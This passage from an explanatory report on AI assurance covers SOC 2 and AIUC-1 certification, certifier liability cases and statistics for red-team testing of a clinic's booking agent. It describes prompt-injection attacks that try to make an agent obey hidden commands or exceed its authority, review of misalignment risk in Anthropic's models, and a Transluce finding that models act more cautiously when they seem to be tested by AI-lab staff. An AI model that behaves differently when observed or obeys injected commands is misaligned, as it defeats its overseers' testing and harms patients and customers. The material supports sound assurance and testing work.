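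### What a SOC 2 report adds

SOC 2, short for System and Organization Controls 2, is older and isn't specific to AI. Licensed independent accountants use the AICPA's criteria to assess a company's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The criteria cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which of the others to include.

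A Type 1 report describes controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, a Type 1 report might show that the developer had a rule for closing the accounts of staff who leave, and a Type 2 report could also show whether the developer closed the accounts of the six people who left that spring. The clinic should ask for a Type 2 report because it covers whether the controls worked.

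A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion and is not a certificate, though people often call companies "SOC 2 certified". The opinion can be partly unfavourable, so having a report doesn't prove that the controls worked.

A developer with excellent controls over staff accounts could still sell an agent that obeys commands hidden in a patient's message. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser notes that such risks are outside SOC 2's scope. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI. A second AICPA proposal, made in November and also not yet final, would change how a company must describe its system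 in a SOC 2 report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

### A standard that includes attacks

AIUC, a start-up funded by venture capital, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to cover the risks of AI agents. The standard has more than 50 controls for security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

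Its treatment of unauthorised actions shows how it combines a review of controls with testing. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence would include the agent's tool permissions, its transaction limits and records of its actions. A separate test would then try to make the agent exceed its authority or access restricted data. For the clinic's agent, the auditor might check that the developer had limited it to deleting one booking at a time, and the tester would try to make it delete a whole day's bookings.

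Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC approved, describes thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. These tests make an AIUC-1 certificate much better evidence about the booking agent than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which a certifier can issue without attacking anything.

Some controls are optional, however, including one that requires a person to approve sensitive actions. Two booking agents could therefore both have certificates even if only one asks a receptionist before it cancels an urgent appointment. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and social effects, so a buyer should ask what testing was done.

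If the developer updates the model every month, AIUC's quarterly tests also miss two out of every three versions. A fault introduced the day after a test could affect patients for almost three months before the next one.

KPMG has an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its own agents, and names the coding company Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey among other holders. KPMG is also joining AIUC's consortium of more than 250 security leaders, who help shape the standard. The consortium gives AIUC advice from people who buy and use agents, but some of them also work for companies that need to meet the standard.

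Since June 2026, companies in a public register run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The mark depends on AIUC's certificate, and the alliance helped to develop AIUC-1, so a buyer shouldn't treat the mark as a second, independent assessment.

### Who checks AIUC?

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance for AI agents, and certification makes an agent eligible for it. No outside accreditation body approves the auditors. By November 2026, Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm with full approval, had joined Schellman as an auditor. The security company Coalfire (2026) announced its provisional approval in May.

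The developer chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has the usual incentive to be lenient. Zeltser notes that audit firms offering "fast and easy" work have already damaged confidence in SOC reports. He also writes that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the developer decides what counts as one and which of its agents to submit for certification. A developer with five agents could truthfully advertise an AIUC-1 certificate even if only one of them would pass the audit.

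AIUC's position is more unusual because it earns more if more developers seek certificates, and strict tests may put some of them off. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company the opposite incentive, because it would lose money if certified agents caused accidents. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays. Suppose passing a doubtful agent would earn AIUC $50,000 and add a 2% chance of a $5 million claim. If AIUC paid the whole claim, the expected cost would be $100,000, so it should refuse. If other insurers paid nine-tenths of it, AIUC's expected cost would be $10,000, and passing the agent would be profitable.

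GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast with an AIUC co-founder and Schellman's head of AI, says the insurance works through Lloyd's of London, a market where insurers share large risks. This might help, because those insurers would have their own reasons to check AIUC's tests. But the incentive disappears if a certified developer buys no insurance through AIUC, and is weak for harms the policy doesn't cover.

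In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC acknowledged its commercial interest. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence", where many buyers are wrong in the same way at once. AIUC could reduce the problem by submitting its certification work to an outside body such as ANAB and by publishing how many agents fail.

In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The pairing makes sense because an attacker could reach patient records through the agent, which AIUC-1 covers, or through an employee's old account,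 which SOC 2 covers. Accountants also have professional rules on independence and can lose their licences for breaking them. But those rules don't make AIUC independent of its own standard, so a buyer should still ask who ran the technical tests and who paid them.

### Britain's decision to start with people

The UK government described a wider version of this problem in its September 2025 roadmap. It found that existing certificates of skill in AI assurance were hard to judge, and that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS. It also cited World Privacy Forum research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

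It judged the market too young for accrediting firms or certifying their methods, so it chose to start with the people who do the work. BCS, the professional body for computing, had called for a register, and the UK Cyber Security Council already offered a model for setting professional standards in a similar field.

Starting with people is difficult because there isn't much suitable training, and qualifying auditors wouldn't change who pays them. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. It also found that people who audit governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who do technical assessments need to know more about complex AI systems. The clinic needs someone who can attack a booking agent, and it couldn't tell from a single qualification for "AI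 auditors" which kind of auditor it was hiring.

The government planned a consortium to draw up its code of ethics and skills framework, and work out what information assessors need from clients. A separate £11 million fund for new ways of testing advanced AI was due to open to applications in spring 2026.

In the meantime, UKAS has accredited BSI, and CREST has two private schemes for accrediting firms. These don't give Britain a general way to approve AI assurance firms, but a buyer can now find an approved firm for some specific jobs.

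### Turning a certificate into a duty

A developer can let a voluntary certificate lapse without breaking any promise, unless a customer has written it into the contract. Even then, if the contract says only that "the supplier is certified to ISO/IEC 42001", the developer may have kept its word if that was true on the day it signed, even if the certificate expires a month later or covers a different part of the business from the one supplying the customer.

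The clinic would do better to have the developer promise to:

- keep an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the team responsible for the booking agent;
- keep an AIUC-1 certificate for the agent in the form the clinic will use;
- report within a few days if anyone suspends, withdraws or narrows either certificate;
- share the results of each quarterly test;
- give notice before changing the model or the agent's tools, and have the changed version tested before the clinic has to use it;
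- let the clinic leave without charge if the developer breaks any of these promises.

The last promise, the clinic's right to leave, may be the most valuable. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and the clinic probably hasn't lost anything if a certificate lapses for two months without an accident. The right to leave still gives the developer a reason to renew it.

The promise to test changes would help the clinic more after an accident. Suppose the developer replaces the model without testing the new one, which then obeys a hidden command that the old one ignored. The clinic can argue that a test would have caught the fault. It would have a much harder time showing that an expired ISO/IEC 42001 certificate made any difference.

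A small clinic may have to accept the developer's standard terms, but it can still choose between developers. It may also benefit if a large hospital group has already demanded a certificate, because the developer can show that certificate to its other customers. A developer that promises the hospital group it will keep its agent certified also has a reason to demand notice of changes from the company that supplies its model.

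### What to read before relying on a report

The clinic should ask for the full report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, because a certificate or logo leaves out most of the information the clinic needs.

| What to look for | Why it matters to the clinic |
|---|---|
| Scope | The report should name the agent, its tools and the data it can reach. Zeltser warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer actually uses. |
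| Exclusions | The assessor may have left out the calendar connection or the company that supplies the model. |
| Version | The developer may have changed the model, the agent's instructions or its permissions since the test. |
| Date | A SOC 2 Type 2 report for January to June contains no evidence about July. For AIUC-1, the latest quarterly test matters as well as the annual audit. |
| Findings | Some faults may still be open, or the developer may have repaired them without a second test. |

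Exclusions are easy to miss in a SOC 2 report. The accountant can leave out the controls of a company the developer relies on, such as its cloud host. The report may also list controls that customers are supposed to operate. If the developer's controls work only when customers remove former employees' access, and the clinic never does, a favourable report won't protect its patient records.

The clinic also has to compare the report with its own setup. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificates don't by themselves show that a customer has configured and controlled its system properly. It recommended a new assessment after any change that could affect risk, including changes to an agent's tools, permissions, memory or users.

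Suppose AIUC tested the booking agent when it could only read and change the calendar, and the clinic then lets it take payments. The certificate is not evidence that the agent will handle refunds safely. AIUC advises retesting only what a change affects, if the customer can show that the rest is unaffected. The clinic could therefore hire a security vendor to attack the payment function and anything connected to it, without paying to repeat the whole assessment.

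## When certified companies and products failed

Reading a report closely won't help the clinic if the assessor missed something important. Certifiers of medical devices and payment systems have approved companies that were already breaking the rules, and people who were injured or lost money have sued those certifiers. None of these cases involved AI, but the judges had to decide two questions that firms that red-team AI will also face: how thoroughly a certifier must check, and which outsiders can sue a careless one.

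### Breast implants filled with the wrong gel

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body under EU medical device law. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval several times. In March 2004 it also approved the implants' design, which specified a gel from the American company Nusil.

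By then PIP had been filling implants with a cheap, unapproved gel for more than a year, since October 2002. TÜV checked PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. French government inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. PIP had sold nearly a million implants, and an estimated 400,000 people were victims, most of them in Latin America.

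PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection. An appeal court later sentenced its founder to four years in prison for fraud, including fraud against TÜV. The women sued TÜV because, unlike PIP, it was still in business.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV and argued that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the wrong gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of a notified body. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court answered that:

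- a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records;
- if there is evidence that a device may break the rules, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations;
- notified bodies are there to protect the people who end up using the devices, but national law decides when those people can sue a careless one.

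On the last point, national law can't treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones, or make them practically impossible to win. Within those limits, a patient could still win in one country and lose in another on the same facts. That had already happened with PIP. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, written before the ruling, noted that a French court had found TÜV liable, but no German court that heard a PIP case had done so.

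French courts also disagreed with one another. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, so some 1,700 women had to repay their compensation. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned the reversal in October 2018. In 2021, the Versailles appeal court ruled for TÜV, while Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) and Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) ruled against it. The Paris court awarded patients advance payments of €3,000 to €6,000 each.

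### What the auditors should have noticed

The Cour de cassation confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV had been at fault, based on PIP's purchasing records for 2004 (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, 2023). That year PIP made about 20,000 implants of the approved design, as many as in the previous three years together, but bought none of the approved Nusil gel. It had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer system but had not falsified the figures for Nusil.

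Under *Schmitt*, notified bodies don't normally have to read business records. But these auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, and they told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The appeal court decided that the missing gel was an obvious anomaly and should have prompted a surprise visit. A visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Asking Nusil about its deliveries would have exposed it too. The Cour de cassation accepted this reasoning.

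TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was much harder than it sounds. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel among many materials, allow for old stock and cancelled orders, and compare the result with the output of one type of implant. TÜV said nobody would do that without a reason to be suspicious, and that the implants' rupture rate had stayed close to the average, at around 0.04%, until late 2009. Its lawyer also said that "it was not its role to track down the fraud".

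This argument is much weaker for a year in which PIP bought no gel than it would be if PIP had bought slightly less than it needed. Old stock might have explained the gap, but the auditors could have asked to see it.

An auditor checking whether a developer kept its safety promises, as Illinois will require, can make the same kind of comparison. For example, a developer might have promised an outside test before every release, but released 12 versions last year and paid for three tests. An auditor who has seen both numbers should ask why, though there may be a good explanation, such as a single contract that covered several versions.

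TÜV's French sister company, which had carried out many of the audits as a subcontractor, argued that only the notified body could be responsible for the certificate. The Cour de cassation disagreed and held the sister company at fault for its own carelessness. The AI Act makes notified bodies fully responsible for their subcontractors, but on the French court's reasoning, an injured person could also sue a red team that worked as one.

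The 2023 rulings didn't end the litigation. The Aix court had blamed TÜV for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud began, and the Cour de cassation quashed that part of its judgment as contradictory. It also quashed the whole Versailles ruling and the Paris court's decision to limit TÜV's liability to the period after September 2006, which had excluded several hundred women. It sent all these matters to the appeal court in Lyon. Thirteen years after the inspectors found the gel, thousands of women were still going through individual medical assessments.

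### A payment processor that kept the card numbers

CardSystems processed card payments for American shops. One of its customers was Merrick Bank, which handled card transactions for about 125,000 merchants and had to reimburse Visa and Mastercard for losses that its processors caused. Merrick therefore refused to let CardSystems process any payments until it had a certificate under Visa's security programme.

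CardSystems hired Savvis, an information technology company, to get it certified. In June 2004 Savvis reported that CardSystems had "implemented sufficient security solutions" (quoted in Hunton Privacy Blog, *Liability for Data Security Auditors*, 2009) and recommended that Visa recognise it as fully compliant. Visa did, and Merrick let CardSystems start work. In May 2005 CardSystems told Merrick that hackers had broken in. The hackers may have obtained as many as 40 million card numbers.

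According to Merrick, a forensic investigation found that CardSystems had stored unencrypted card data for more than five years, including when Savvis approved CardSystems. Merrick also said that assessors had spent at most three days on site, in 2003, and that nobody had visited for the 2004 report. Merrick sued Savvis for $16 million for negligence and negligent misrepresentation (making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it).

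Savvis asked the court to end the case before trial. It had never dealt with Merrick and had stamped every page of its report "confidential" and "not for redistribution". In *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona applied a rule that many American states use when carelessly supplied information causes only financial loss. The supplier is liable only to a limited group of people whom it means to guide, or knows its client means to guide, in a particular kind of transaction. It isn't liable to other people just because it could predict that they might read the information and act on it.

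The judge found that Merrick had described such a group. Merrick said that only seven banks had wanted to work with CardSystems, and that it had made the certificate a condition of its own deal. If Merrick could prove that Savvis knew banks in this position were waiting for its report, Savvis could owe them a duty of care despite the stamp. The judge let both claims continue.

In *Cumis Insurance Society Inc v. Merrick Bank Corporation et al* (2008), however, the same judge dismissed an insurer's negligence and misrepresentation claims against Savvis over the same breach. Cumis had insured credit unions that issued cards to the public, and its claims failed because nothing distinguished those credit unions from everyone else in the Visa and Mastercard systems.

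The 2010 order only allowed Merrick to continue its case. The judge had to assume that Merrick's account was true, so the order isn't a finding that Savvis was careless. It also doesn't show whether Merrick recovered any money.

The difference between Merrick and Cumis is still useful to a buyer of AI. Suppose the developer of the booking agent tells its security vendor that three hospital groups won't sign until they have seen the vendor's report. Those hospitals are in much the same position as Merrick. The clinic, which finds the report on the developer's website six months later, is closer to the credit unions. If the clinic wants to be able to sue over a careless report, then before buying it should ask the vendor to address the report to the clinic or agree in writing that the clinic may rely on it.

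### A magazine's seal of approval

The limited group rule concerns money. California's courts have been more generous to people who suffer physical injuries.

In March 1966 a woman named Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor while wearing them, and was badly hurt. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, which told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". Hanberry sued the shop, the importer and the magazine's publisher, Hearst. She said she had bought the shoes because of the seal, and that the magazine had either not tested them or tested them carelessly.

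The trial judge threw out her claims against Hearst, but in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal revived the claim for negligent misrepresentation. The court reasoned that Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit. The seal's only purpose was to persuade people to buy, and it implied that someone with some expertise had independently examined the product. The court concluded that Hearst owed buyers ordinary care in awarding the seal, even though it had no contract with them.

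Hearst argued that "good ones" was only an opinion. The court held that this didn't matter, because Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested party with special knowledge. The seal also promised a refund or replacement for defective products, but the court wouldn't let Hearst use that promise to limit its liability to someone who was injured.

The court did limit Hearst's liability. Hanberry couldn't hold Hearst to a warranty, or make it pay without proving carelessness, as she might have done with a manufacturer. Hearst had at most claimed to have examined samples, so it shouldn't have to pay if the design was sound and one pair had a manufacturing defect. Copies of software are identical, unlike shoes, but customers set them up differently. By the same logic, a certifier that carefully tested the developer's standard booking agent probably wouldn't have to pay for harm caused by one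 clinic's bad instructions to its copy.

*Hanberry* is a fairly weak precedent. The court ruled only that the claim could proceed, and did not decide Hearst's argument that everyone knows new soles are slippery. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), another California appeal court called *Hanberry* the state's only reported decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine, and refused to apply it to *Seventeen*.

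### An accountant's clean opinion

Osborne Computer sold the first portable personal computer for the mass market. By autumn 1982 its sales had reached $10 million a month, and it was planning to sell shares to the public. The accounting firm Arthur Young audited its 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000, and gave them a clean opinion. Investors put money in, but then a new model ran into manufacturing trouble, IBM's personal computer took over the market, and Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983.

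The investors sued Arthur Young. Their expert found more than 40 failings in the audit and calculated that the small profit had really been a loss of over $3 million. A senior auditor at the firm had identified $1.3 million of unrecorded debts and recommended a letter to Osborne's board about weak controls, but his superiors didn't send one. The jury cleared Arthur Young of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but found it professionally negligent, and awarded the investors about $4.3 million.

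In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), the California Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to two. It held that only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, and gave three main reasons.

First, the auditor could end up paying damages far out of proportion to its fault. The client writes the accounts, supplies the information and decides who sees the report, while the auditor is "a watchdog, not a bloodhound". Yet when the client fails, the auditor is often the only party left that can pay. Second, investors and lenders can protect themselves by commissioning their own audit, asking for better terms or refusing to invest. Third, the court doubted that more lawsuits would produce better audits. Auditors might instead turn away young companies in risky industries, which are the clients most likely to collapse.

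Outsiders still have two possible claims under *Bily*. People whom the auditor meant to influence in a particular kind of transaction can sue for negligent misrepresentation, under the limited group rule that the Arizona court later applied to Savvis. For example, if an auditor knows that its client wants the report to borrow $50,000, the lender may be able to sue even if nobody told the auditor which lender it would be. If the auditor commits deliberate fraud, anyone who could foreseeably have relied on the report can sue. A security vendor that knowingly leaves a serious flaw out of its report to please the developer therefore can't count on *Bily* to protect it.

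Carol Leining paid extra for chicken with an "American Humane Certified" label, then sued the certifier, claiming that the birds had lived no better than any others. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc* (2021), the California Court of Appeal rejected her claim. She couldn't rely on *Hanberry*, because she had lost only money, or on *Bily*, because the certifier had addressed its label to everyone who buys chicken, "the opposite of a limited group".

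Oddly, this means that the more widely a certifier advertises its mark, the fewer people can sue it for a financial loss. A certifier that misleads seven banks may have to pay them, while one that misleads a million shoppers may owe them nothing for negligence. The court's worry about unlimited claims is real, but when small losses are spread over many buyers, the rule leaves regulators and competitors to deal with careless certifiers.

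### Which of them a red team resembles

Most red-teaming firms are more like Arthur Young than *Good Housekeeping*. The developer hires the firm, decides what it may attack, supplies the access and controls who reads the report. Ordinary customers seldom see the report, which depends on the testers' judgement. If a careless test causes only financial loss, a California court would probably apply *Bily*.

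A testing firm's position is closer to that of *Good Housekeeping* when it lets the developer put its name on the product. On the page where clinics buy the booking agent, "Red-teamed by" followed by a well-known name serves the same purpose as the seal on the shoes. AIUC, which issues certificates that developers can advertise, is in a similar position. The badge gives injured people a possible claim, but it doesn't help those who have only lost money.

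| Who sues the vendor | What happened | What California law would probably allow |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that hired it | The vendor skipped tests it had promised to do | A claim for negligence or breach of contract |
| A hospital group that the vendor knew was waiting for its report | It bought the agent because of a false statement in the report, and lost money | A claim for negligent misrepresentation |
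| A clinic that found the report online | It lost money in the same way | Nothing, unless the vendor committed fraud |
| A patient of that clinic | She suffered a physical injury after the clinic relied on the report | Possibly a claim for negligent misrepresentation |

The patient's claim is the least certain, because she never saw the report or a badge, whereas Hanberry had seen the seal. But the rule the court applied in *Hanberry* also covers a third person whom the supplier of false information should expect to be put in danger when someone else acts on it. Suppose the vendor reports, without testing it, that the agent can't cancel an urgent appointment without a receptionist's approval, and the claim is false. The clinic relies on the report and stops checking cancellations by hand. The agent then cancels the patient's appointment, and her condition gets worse. The vendor could easily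 have foreseen who would be hurt.

The reasons behind *Bily* are also weaker in her case. Unlike an investor, she can't commission her own red team or negotiate with the developer. A vendor that tests an agent for clinics has some idea of how many patients the agent might affect, so its liability is less open-ended than that of an auditor whose report could circulate throughout a financial market. The court's third reason still applies, because if vendors fear claims from patients, some will stop testing medical agents, and a clinic is worse off with an untested agent than with an imperfectly tested one.

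Vendors can reduce the risk without refusing the work by making statements they can check against their own records, such as "We tried 300 hidden commands on version 4.2, and 12 succeeded." A claim like "The agent is safe for use in clinics" covers settings the vendor never saw and would be more useful to a patient's lawyer. A vendor should also decide before it starts who may rely on the report, and put that in the contract, because a "confidential" stamp was not enough to get the case against Savvis dismissed.

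## How much a test or certificate shows

Most of the schemes require an assessor who is independent of the company being assessed, knows how to do the work and gets enough access. They also require the assessment to be repeated before it is too old to trust. These requirements should make assessments more accurate, but the evidence that they do is uneven. The best evidence is about independence and comes from factories in India.

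### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An outside auditor visits three times a year and measures the pollution. The rules for auditors looked strict on paper. Each team needed members with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its approval for filing inaccurate reports.

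But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying them about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing all the required samples, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They picked about half at random and changed how the audits worked there:

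- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

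Auditors at the factories that kept the old system reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but when the colleges took their own readings, 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Many firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it more honestly when the factory no longer controlled their income and somebody might check their readings.

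The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

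Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell how much each one contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

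### Could AI audits work the same way?

In most of the AI schemes, as in Gujarat's old system, the audited company chooses and pays its assessor. This is true even in schemes like California's, where the fee can't depend on the result. The EU comes closest to random assignment when a company makes both a high-risk system and its underlying model, because the Commission then assigns the work to a notified body. The June draft in Congress comes closest to the colleges' visits, because it would let the Director order a second audit to check whether it reaches the same result as the first.

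The Gujarat system would transfer most easily to audits of whether a developer kept its promises. Suppose an Illinois auditor reports that a developer had outsiders test its filter before each of last year's 12 releases. A second auditor could pick three of those releases at random and ask for the contracts and test logs. If any of the three tests never took place, the first auditor was careless or dishonest.

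Red-teaming is harder to re-check than chimney emissions. Two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but a second red team may be luckier or more inventive than the first and find a flaw it missed. A bonus for agreement would encourage both teams to stick to obvious attacks, while a bonus for each flaw would encourage them to report trivial ones. The second team could at least repeat the attacks that the first one recorded, which would expose a vendor that invented its results but not one that barely tried.

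Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of firms to choose from. Gujarat's experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. There are probably enough testing firms for booking agents, but perhaps not for the most advanced models. An assessor needs time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases.

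The fall in pollution will be the hardest result to reproduce, because Gujarat's regulator could have a factory's electricity cut off, while a developer in Illinois can ignore its auditor's recommendations. More honest reports would still help customers choose between developers, but they might not make a model safer.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

An independent assessor can still be wrong if it sees too little or has no reliable method. Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and in 2026 it asked METR to review several of these reports.

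*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) considers whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

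The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but had little chance of finding a problem that Anthropic had missed or left out. Still, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

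METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. The extra access probably improved METR's judgement, but it left readers less able to check that judgement. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a different reviewer might have reached another conclusion.

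A lack of agreed methods also makes competence hard to judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An accreditor can check whether a laboratory follows an established method for testing milk, but can't do the same for a reviewer of catastrophic risk until there is an established method for that work. Cotra wants developers to publish more of their evidence so that outsiders can work out what good standards would look like.

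Access can also conflict with independence. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, because even a million documents can be useless to them. But he worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks will become too friendly to criticise it. Rotating the auditors might help, though each new team would have to learn how the company works.

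### Would another tester get the same result?

An AI model is harder to test than a chimney because it may react to the tester. Krywko reports that in August 2026 researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. The problem is harder to spot in newer models because their written reasoning doesn't show that they have recognised the user, as older models' reasoning sometimes did.

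The booking agent might therefore behave more safely for a vendor whose test messages look like a security expert's work than for a patient. Chiodo recommends checking samples of what a model does when it doesn't detect that it's being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't let testers anticipate new problems. The clinic could address both concerns by having the vendor attack a test copy and then reviewing some real conversations while protecting patients' privacy.

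A pass or fail result can hide an important disagreement when a reviewer and a developer agree on the overall conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

The clinic can estimate how many flaws testing has missed by hiring two vendors to test the same version independently and comparing their findings. Suppose the first finds 15 flaws and the second finds 12, nine of which the first also found. The second vendor therefore found 60% of the flaws the first did. If it also found 60% of all the agent's flaws, there are about 20 in total. The two vendors together found 18, so about two are left.

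If the two vendors had found only three of the same flaws, the second would have found 20% of the flaws the first one found. The same calculation would then give a total of about 60 flaws, of which the vendors would have found 24 and missed about 36.

These estimates are usually too low, because some flaws are easy for every tester to find and others are hard for all of them. Two vendors that use the same public list of attacks could agree perfectly and miss the same flaws. A small overlap between their findings is still a clear sign that the clinic should keep testing.

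### What 1,000 failed attacks show

Suppose the vendor picks 1,000 hidden commands at random from a large collection, tries each one on the booking agent, and all of them fail. A hidden command could still work.

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So if the true success rate were 0.3% or higher, the vendor would see at least one success in at least 95% of such tests. Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%.

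That still allows up to 300 successes in 100,000 attempts. When every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so 10,000 failures in a row would lower it to 0.03%. To show that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, the vendor would need about 300,000 failures and no successes.

Even the 0.3% figure is too favourable, partly because the attempts are seldom independent. A vendor might take 50 ideas and write 20 versions of each. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the vendor has effectively run only 50 tests, and the limit rises to about 6% of ideas.

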